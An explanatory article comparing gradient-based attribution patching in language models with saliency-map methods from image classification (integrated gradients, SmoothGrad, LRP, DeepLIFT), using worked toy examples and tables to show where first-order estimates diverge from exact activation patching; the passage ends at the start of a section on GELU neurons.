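# Saliency-map lessons from vision for gradient approximations of activation patching in language models

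## Activation patching, its gradient estimate and the saliency map

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability technique for finding which parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the output of one part with the output that part had on a different prompt, completes the run, and measures how much the model's answer changes. This is slow because each part needs its own run. Attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effects of all the parts at once from a gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each internal value.

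Researchers working on image classifiers had used gradients in much the same way since 2013, to mark the pixels behind a classification. Over the next eight years they documented several ways in which the resulting pictures mislead. Those lessons apply to language models to the extent that the two calculations are alike. They are almost the same, with the important difference that a patching estimate, unlike a saliency map, can be compared with a correct answer.

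### The parts that researchers patch

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer OpenAI model that is still a common test case.

Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the earlier layers.

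Each layer contains attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads carry information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then outputs the sum of the values, weighted by these numbers. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it takes. The MLP processes each position separately, using a large set of neurons that each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

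Layer normalization subtracts the stream vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the effect of adding something to the stream depends on how large the stream already is. After the last layer and a final normalization, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

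Most of this is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, which a gradient describes exactly. Errors in a gradient estimate come from the other steps, which are mainly the multiplication of queries by keys, the softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by values, the neurons' nonlinear activation function and the division in the normalization.

### Activation patching on the indirect-object task

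The usual test case is indirect-object identification, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small on such sentences by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

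Patching needs a second prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the gradient estimate, Nanda changes one word so that Mary gives the bag and the right answer is "John". Both prompts are in English, mention a store and call for a name. Components that deal only with those things have about the same activation on either prompt, so swapping it has almost no effect. Patching therefore reveals the components that keep track of who gave the bag.

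*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, counts two prompts and three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. The first pass runs the base prompt and records the logit difference. The second runs the other prompt and stores the activations, the values that the components produce. The third runs the base prompt again, puts the stored activation of one component in place of its own, and recomputes everything after it. Write M(a) for the logit difference on the base prompt as a function of that component's activation a, and a′ for the same component's activation on the second prompt. The exact effect is

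Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

A sweep repeats the third pass for every component of interest. When Nanda swept the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the patches that restored the answer were at the second mention of the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers. The position changed around layers 7 and 8.

The results of activation patching depend on which prompt serves as the base. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Denoising puts activations from the normal ("clean") prompt into a run on the altered ("corrupted") one to find patches that restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find patches that break it. Suppose the model answers correctly as long as either of two components, A or B, works. Noising either one alone has no effect because the other still works, but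 denoising either one alone restores the answer. If the model needs both A and B, noising either one alone breaks the behaviour, and denoising either one alone doesn't restore it.

The choice of metric also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because components contribute to logits fairly directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. In the factual-recall experiments on the larger GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), measuring probability made the last token of the sentence's subject look clearly more important than measuring the logit difference did.

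Activation patching also requires many runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would require its own forward pass, and the whole sweep would have to be repeated for each new pair of prompts.

### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching avoids the third pass. Write δ = a′ − a for the patch difference; for a head's output, both a and δ are vectors. A Taylor expansion of the metric around the base prompt's activation gives

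M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δ · Hδ + higher-order terms.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the metric with respect to each entry of a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. Subtract M(a) from both sides and the left side is the exact effect Δ. Attribution patching (AtP) keeps the first term on the right and drops everything after it:

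AtP = δ · ∇M(a).

As an invented example, suppose a head's output has two entries, (1.0, 0.5) on the base prompt and (0.2, 0.9) on the other, and the gradient is (2, −1). The patch changes the output by (−0.8, 0.4), so the estimated change in the logit difference is −0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −2.0.

The gradient estimate's error starts at the second-order term, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes as the curvature of the metric in the direction of the patch. The error is small when the patch is small or the metric is nearly linear between the two activations. Nanda had already found that the estimate was decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for the whole residual stream.

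Attribution patching covers the entire model with two forward passes and one backward pass. One forward pass on each prompt supplies every a and every a′. One backward pass on the base prompt supplies the gradients for all components, because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the intermediate gradients on its way from output to input. For GPT-2 XL, activation patching each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, and Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher patches whole layers first and splits up only the ones that matter.

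Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend using the estimate as a first filter, ranking the components by it and then patching the top of the list exactly. An estimate that is wrongly near zero is therefore much worse than one that is too high. Exact patching reveals the overestimate, but a component with an estimate near zero ranks too low to be checked.

### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the same expansion. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes by computing a score S(I) for each class from the image I. Near any particular image, the score is roughly linear in the pixels, S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at that image and takes one backward pass to compute. A saliency map shows the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across channels if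 the image has several colour channels. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the brightest pixels of the map.

A saliency map consists of slopes computed on a single image, whereas attribution patching multiplies a slope by a distance. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a toy forecast, in which an investor's capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An investor deciding where to put the next euro needs the slopes, 1.05 and 10. But if 1,000 euros are in the first investment and 10 in the second, they contribute 1,050 and 100 euros, which reverses their order of importance. Gradient-times-input, which multiplies each pixel by its slope, computes these contributions. It implicitly compares the image with one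 where every pixel is zero. With another reference image, the distance is the input minus the reference.

### One template for both fields

Put a component's activation in place of the pixels, the logit difference in place of the class score and the second prompt in place of the reference image, and gradient-times-(input minus reference) turns into attribution patching. Only the sign changes. Image methods report what the input contributes compared with the reference, (a − a′) · ∇M(a), while patching reports what happens on moving to the second prompt, (a′ − a) · ∇M(a). Up to that convention, the methods that multiply by a distance have the form

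score = patch difference × multiplier,

where for vectors the product means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

The form also covers methods that alter the gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved that versions of two image methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, are equivalent to multiplying the input (or its difference from a reference) by a gradient with modified slopes at the nonlinear functions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the patch difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a multiplier from layer-wise relevance propagation.

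Even exact patching fits. Moving in a straight line from a to a′, the metric changes by the patch difference times the average gradient along the way:

Δ = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt.

Ancona and colleagues give the corresponding identity for blanking out a single input feature. Attribution patching therefore uses the slope at the start of the step, whereas the exact answer requires the average slope over the whole step.

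| Method | Difference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | none | absolute gradient at the input |
| Gradient-times-input | input minus zero | gradient at the input |
| Attribution patching | activation on the second prompt minus activation on the base prompt | gradient on the base prompt |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | same as attribution patching | result of a modified backward pass on the base prompt |
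| Exact activation patching | same as attribution patching | gradient averaged along the line between the two activations |

### Checking an estimate

Image researchers also had a counterpart to exact patching, called occlusion, which covers part of the picture with a blank patch and reruns the network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the resulting change in output equals the first-order Taylor terms of the covered pixels plus all the higher-order terms that involve them. Occlusion is therefore related to its gradient estimate as activation patching is to attribution patching. But occlusion did not settle which image method was right. Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the patch changed the map, with the main subject standing out only under larger patches. They also gave the lack of a common benchmark as one reason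 nobody had yet compared the methods comprehensively.

An attribution-patching score predicts the result of one specific run of the model, so anyone with enough computing time can check it by doing that run. Kramár and colleagues did so on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlate estimates with exact effects over 100 prompt pairs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the average absolute error instead. This is stricter in one respect, because estimates that are all exactly double the exact effects still correlate perfectly with them.

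The exact run gives the true effect of an intervention, but that effect may not reflect a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would be just as small.

Fidelity is the closeness of an estimate to the exact effect of the same component. Papers often call this "faithfulness", which is confusing, because the same word has an established meaning for circuits. A circuit is the set of components that a researcher holds responsible for a behaviour, and circuit faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when only those components keep working. Wang and colleagues kept a circuit of 26 heads, replaced the activations of the other heads with averages, and came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the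 circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a rescaled version,

(L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅)),

with L(C) the metric for the circuit alone, L(M) for the intact model and L(∅) for a model with every component averaged out.

High fidelity on single components does not guarantee that a circuit built from them is faithful, as Zhang and colleagues caution about their own results. In the earlier example of a model that needs only A or B, noising either component alone has exactly zero effect. An estimate with perfect fidelity therefore scores both at zero, and a researcher who keeps only the high-scoring components discards both and loses the behaviour.

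Gradient estimates with low fidelity can still find a good circuit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak match between estimated and exact effects for the connections between components (R² = 0.27, with estimates about double the exact effects). Yet its main claim, stated in its title, is that the estimates beat an automated circuit search. This is possible because finding a circuit only requires the right connections to rank near the top.

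## Gradient saliency and the saturation problem, 2013 to 2017

Researchers used gradients to explain single classifications before they applied them to deep image networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained the classification of a data point by the gradient of the class probability at that point. One of their classifiers predicted whether a molecule causes mutations. The gradient for the presence of an epoxide (a reactive three-atom ring) was positive for most molecules but just below zero for steroids. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic, but a ranking of features over the whole data set would have hidden this exception.

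Baehrens and colleagues also considered the case where the gradient is zero. Suppose three clusters of points lie in a row and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, even though moving far enough left or right would change the classification. The second derivatives at that point still show which axis matters. On a plateau they are zero too, and Baehrens and colleagues conceded that the gradient approach gives no meaningful explanation there.

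### From gradients to gradient-times-input

Simonyan and colleagues had some evidence that a deep network's gradients contain real information. They used each saliency map to start a colour segmentation, drew a box around the result and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, was trained on location labels. So the bright pixels tend to lie on the object, but the contest didn't test whether a pixel's brightness predicts the effect of changing it.

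The raw maps were also noisy. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved them substantially. They justified the product with the same Taylor expansion that attribution patching uses, but with zero in place of the second prompt's activation. One of their own tests used a network for detecting two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, in the same stretch of DNA. In the sequence they plotted, gradient-times-input still missed GATA.

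Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, objected to multiplying the gradient by the input because a pixel with the value zero can never appear on the resulting map. If black is zero, a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background gets a map without the ball. They also suspected that some of the apparent sharpness came from edges in the photograph. The objection about zeros does not apply to patching, because a component with a patch difference of zero has the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing.

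### Two examples of saturation

Saturation is the more serious problem. A function is saturated at an input if its gradient there is near zero but a larger change to the input would change the output.

Take y = min(1, x), which rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. Let the input be 2 and the reference 0. Moving to the reference changes y by exactly −1, from 1 to 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the input difference of −2 gives an estimate of 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to show that gradients violate sensitivity, their requirement that if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

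The error depends on the starting point. For a move from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the exact change of 1. When the estimate serves only as a filter, this overestimate does less harm than the estimate of 0.

A related error comes from the sharp bend in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) considered a ReLU with output max(0, x − 10). The gradient-times-input score is zero just below x = 10 but jumps to slightly more than 10 just above it, even though the output is still close to zero.

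Their example of saturation has two inputs and amounts to y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so y doesn't change. Setting both to 0 lowers y by 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues counted this against both gradients and methods that change one input at a time, since both overlook inputs that together produce the whole output. The complaint is reasonable if the aim is to share out credit, but the gradient here exactly predicts the effect of patching either input alone, which is zero. Any method that gives both inputs credit therefore moves away from exact patching, whereas a better multiplier for y = min(1, x) would bring the estimate closer to it. Because "saturation" covers both cases, a method said to fix it may improve or reduce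 fidelity to patching.

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined several real networks, including an image classifier and a small language model, and described saturation as widespread across inputs. They also observed that a network can saturate as a whole, not only in individual neurons.

### Noisy gradients

A gradient can also be unreliable because it changes too quickly between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained networks with random weights, a single input and output, and layers of 200 ReLUs, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, with almost no correlation between neighbouring inputs.

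Their explanation relies on counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active neurons. On a typical pair of inputs, half of a layer's neurons are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so only half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. The fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L over L layers, reaching about 0.001 after ten layers.

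Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this down greatly. When Balduzzi and colleagues combined them with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples, the correlation fell only as about 1/√L, or to 0.1 after 100 layers. A transformer's residual stream consists of skip connections, so this slower rate is probably the closer comparison for language models. The comparison is still loose, because the theorem doesn't cover attention or trained weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

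Smilkov and colleagues found rapid changes in a trained network as well. They moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the slopes for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and beyond 50 copies the pictures hardly changed. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed averaging gradients over a small box around the data point, to reduce the influence of outliers.

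Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged what "worked best" by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object. They admitted that the network might actually use the scattered pixels, in which case smoothing removes a true part of the explanation. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later criticised the method for adding noise of its own, because some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs. By the paper's measure, this noise makes up as much as 12.62% of a map.

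Averaging nearby gradients does little to fix saturation. In the example y = min(1, x) at x = 2, suppose x ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise is 20% of that range, so σ = 0.4. Only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the averaged gradient is about 0.006, while a correct estimate requires 0.5. The copies would have to spread as far as the reference, and they would spread in every direction, whereas a patch moves the activation in only one.

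### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues averaged along that one direction instead. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), moves all the inputs together in a straight line between the input and the reference, and averages the gradient on the way. With δᵢ for the reference value of input i minus its actual value, and the sign that patching uses, the score is

IGᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + tδ) dt.

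For y = min(1, x), the line runs from x = 2 to x = 0. The slope is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is the exact change in y. For y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the sum falls from 2 to 0. Each input again has an average slope of 0.5 but changes by only −1, so its score is −0.5.

The two scores add up to −1, the change in y when both inputs move. The scores always sum to the output at the reference minus the output at the input, a property called completeness. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues designed to address saturation, also has this property, but it uses finite differences from the reference instead of slopes.

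Completeness is useful for accounting for the total change in output, but it prevents scores from exactly matching the effects of changing each component alone whenever components interact. In the two-input example, the exact single effects are both 0, so scores that match them cannot add up to −1. The same problem occurs in the reverse direction. From (0, 0), raising either input alone to 1 raises y by 1, as the plain gradient predicts, but integrated gradients gives each input 0.5.

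The error can also go the other way. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the point, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none, even though setting x₂ alone to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value from economics would split the credit equally, because it averages over every order in which the inputs could change. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. But in patching, the exact effect is −1 for each input, and neither method gives that effect for both inputs.

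| Function and move | Input | Exact effect of changing it alone | Difference × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x), from 2 to 0 | x | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂), from (1, 1) to (0, 0) | x₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂), from (1, 3) to (0, 0) | x₁ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | x₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 |

These errors arise because all the inputs move along one shared path. If x₁ moved while x₂ stayed fixed, the average gradient would give x₁'s exact effect. But each component would then need its own path, and an ordinary patch gives the same answer in a single run. The shared path can even help a researcher who wants a faithful circuit rather than accurate individual effects, because it gives nonzero scores to two inputs that back each other up.

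Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with further axioms, including that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and that inputs that play identical roles should get equal scores. Among methods that follow a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats such inputs equally. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated errors of the method from errors of the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, caution that such axioms may not be enough to make an explanation useful. For example, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and infinitely many sets of scores have the same sum.

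A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which needs a new gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommended checking the sum and adding steps if it was off. This check can reveal a badly computed integral, but not a problem with the −0.5 scores in the table, because the sum there is correct.

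Attribution patching needs one gradient, so using integrated gradients multiplies the compute by the number of steps. It could still take far less compute than exact patching. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 300 steps along one shared path are equivalent to about 900 forward passes, compared with the 120,000 that Nanda counted for the heads of GPT-2 XL. Researchers later applied integrated gradients to patching.

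### The choice of reference

The scores also depend on where the path ends. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black picture, which contains no object and gets a score near zero from the network. They noted that a picture of random noise would also meet these conditions. For text, they replaced each word with a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much can depend on this choice. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The second network had the same weights, outputs and gradients as the first, so its explanations should have been the same too.

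The raw gradient maps were identical. The gradient-times-input maps differed because the white strokes of the digit now had the value 0 and therefore scored 0, while the black background could now get a nonzero score. The integrated gradients maps changed when the reference was a vector of zeros, but not when it was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value had shifted along with the image. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

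The black reference also failed when the shift was a pattern instead of a single number. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every image, again compensating for it in the biases, and the checkerboard appeared in the saliency maps. They then used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that made both gradient-times-input and integrated gradients show a cat as the explanation of a digit. Of the methods they tested that score inputs against a reference, only the one that derives its reference from the statistics of the data remained reliable.

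Attribution patching avoids this failure. If a constant m is added to a component's activation on every prompt and the next layer subtracts it, both activations in the patch difference shift by m, because both come from the same model. The difference is therefore unchanged: (a′ + m) − (a + m) = a′ − a. A different second prompt still changes the scores, but it also changes the exact effects, because patching from a different prompt is a different experiment on the model.

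## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, 2015 to 2018

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by computing many ordinary gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT need only one backward pass, but they change the calculations in that pass. Both start with a score at the output and pass it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it.

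### Conservation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers. The output neuron's relevance is the classifier's score. A rule then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs, and an input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons it feeds. The shares from each neuron add up to its relevance, so the total is the same in every layer. This property, called conservation, resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, but applies at every step of the propagation.

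Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues gave the example of a linear classifier in which each input's share depends only on the absolute size of its term. The shares add up to the prediction, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy.

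Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't require a gradient. Bach and colleagues also applied it to older image classifiers, some with discontinuous steps, and judged the heatmaps by eye. In the aeroplane pictures, for example, blue sky seemed to contribute to the classification.

### The 0-rule and gradient-times-input

An ordinary neuron j computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and outputs f(zⱼ), where f is the activation function. The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives each input a share proportional to its term in that sum:

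Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

A small example network has no biases and computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂. At the point (1, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 2 and y is 3. Both ReLUs are active, so the gradient of y is 2 + 1 = 3 with respect to x₁ and −1 + 1 = 0 with respect to x₂. Multiplying by the inputs gives gradient-times-input scores of (3, 0).

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 3 at y and assigns 1 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The terms in h₁ are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives −1. The terms in h₂ are 1 and 1, so each input receives 1. The totals for x₁ and x₂ are again (3, 0).

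The two methods agree in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. An active ReLU outputs zⱼ, so the zⱼ in its relevance cancels the zⱼ in the denominator, leaving the ordinary chain rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same result for linear layers and recommends the gradient version because it avoids division.

LRP-0 therefore has the same errors as the gradient. Setting x₁ alone to 0 turns h₁ off and lowers y from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, but both methods give x₁ a score of 3.

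Biases don't affect the equivalence, but they break conservation. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the output is 1, but LRP-0 gives x a relevance of 11. In general, the inputs' shares add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the bias accounts for the remaining Rⱼbⱼ/zⱼ. Bach and colleagues suggested spreading this remainder over the inputs if necessary.

### The epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules

LRP-0 can produce very large positive and negative shares when zⱼ is close to zero. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, with a larger fraction absorbed where zⱼ is small. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), this reduces noise from weak or contradictory contributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a fairly large ε of 0.1 in ReLU networks and obtained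 scores that still resembled gradient-times-input but were more smoothly distributed.

The γ-rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if the weight is positive and zero otherwise. The default γ in the Julia-XAI software package is 0.25, according to its *LRP Rule Overview*. The asymmetry is meant to make explanations more robust, according to *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024). The simple formula assumes that activations are never negative, because a positive weight on a negative activation produces a negative contribution, which the rule would amplify. Activations in a transformer's residual stream can have either sign, so they need a generalized version of the rule that handles the two signs separately.

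As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only (z⁺) rule, which divides relevance among the positive contributions alone. Bach and colleagues' αβ-rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β that add up to 1, and it becomes the z⁺ rule when α = 1 and β = 0. Under the z⁺ rule, no share can exceed the relevance being divided, which makes the scores stable, but an input that lowers the output cannot receive a negative score.

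Here are the results for the network above, with the ε-rule applied in the first layer only:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 3 |
| z⁺ rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Drop in y when that input alone is set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

None of the rules matches both exact effects. The z⁺ rule gives the correct score for x₁ but gives x₂ a score of 1, even though removing x₂ changes nothing.

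Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such mixtures as empirically more faithful to a model than any single rule. But that paper places the γ-rule in the upper layers, whereas Julia-XAI lists it among the rules for lower layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* criticises the need to tune and combine rules for each data set. Researchers who use LRP to approximate patching can at least choose the settings by comparing the estimates with exact patching runs.

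### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to explain the difference between a network's output on an actual input and its output on a reference input. The run on the reference input gives every neuron a reference activation. The multiplier from one neuron to the next is the first neuron's contribution to the second's change from its reference activation, divided by the first's own change. Multipliers combine along paths as derivatives do, so one backward pass computes them all.

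In a linear layer, the multipliers are simply the weights. For an activation function with a single input, the Rescale rule uses the slope of the straight line between the two points,

m = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰),

where z⁰ is the value of z on the reference input. If z and z⁰ are nearly equal, the ordinary derivative takes over to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Biases cancel out of the differences. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11 with reference 0, x therefore gets a score of 1, compared with 11 from LRP-0.

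The Rescale rule applies the same multiplier to everything that enters a neuron, so its attributions can be misleading when inputs cancel each other. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU outputs 0 at both the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so its multiplier is 0 and x₁ gets all the credit, as it does with integrated gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive contributions to a neuron from the negative ones, here +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, but adding it after the negative part changes nothing, so its average effect is 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the negative part. The network then subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, which gives each input a score of 0.5.

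That is the Shapley value for the two groups of contributions. It is only half the exact effect of changing either input alone, but x₂ no longer gets zero, so a filter is less likely to miss it. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* proves that RevealCancel treats interactions within each group the same way Rescale does. So for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where both contributions have the same sign, both rules give each input 0.5.

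Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on images of handwritten digits. They used each method's importance scores to choose up to 20% of an image's pixels to erase, aiming to turn one digit into another. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule increased the target digit's score relative to the original digit's by more than the other backpropagation-based methods did. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input, and the researchers took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon on these images.

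In a test with simulated DNA, a network had to detect whether a sequence contained two different patterns. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and Rescale all occasionally missed one of the patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. But RevealCancel in every layer added noise, so Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale for the earlier, convolutional layers. They argued that a neuron that doesn't fire may have received only noise, and RevealCancel can still give credit to the parts of that noise.

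### One slope for each nonlinear function

In the modified gradients with which Ancona and colleagues unified these methods, the weights stay the same and only the slope at each activation function changes:

| Method | Difference | Slope at each activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | input minus zero | f′(z) |
| LRP with the ε-rule, ε negligible | input minus zero | f(z) / z |
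| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | input minus reference | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) |

A programmer can therefore implement either method by replacing one derivative in standard software. Integrated gradients differs slightly because it averages the gradient of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well in a single step, especially in simple models.

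LRP uses the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, f(z)), which is f(z)/z. For a ReLU, this slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, the same as the derivative. But the line is a sensible summary of the function only if f(0) = 0. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, f(z)/z is about 50, although the sigmoid's derivative is never more than 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with such functions, LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps.

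Their framework also excludes networks that multiply activations together. One of their examples is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) with reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, but the modified backward pass gives each input a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2 instead of 1. Attention also multiplies activations, and researchers later developed separate LRP rules for attention and normalization.

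### Three slopes for a GELU neuron

Many transformers use the GELU activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU. It is defined as GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU is zero at the origin, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and approaches zero again as they become more negative.

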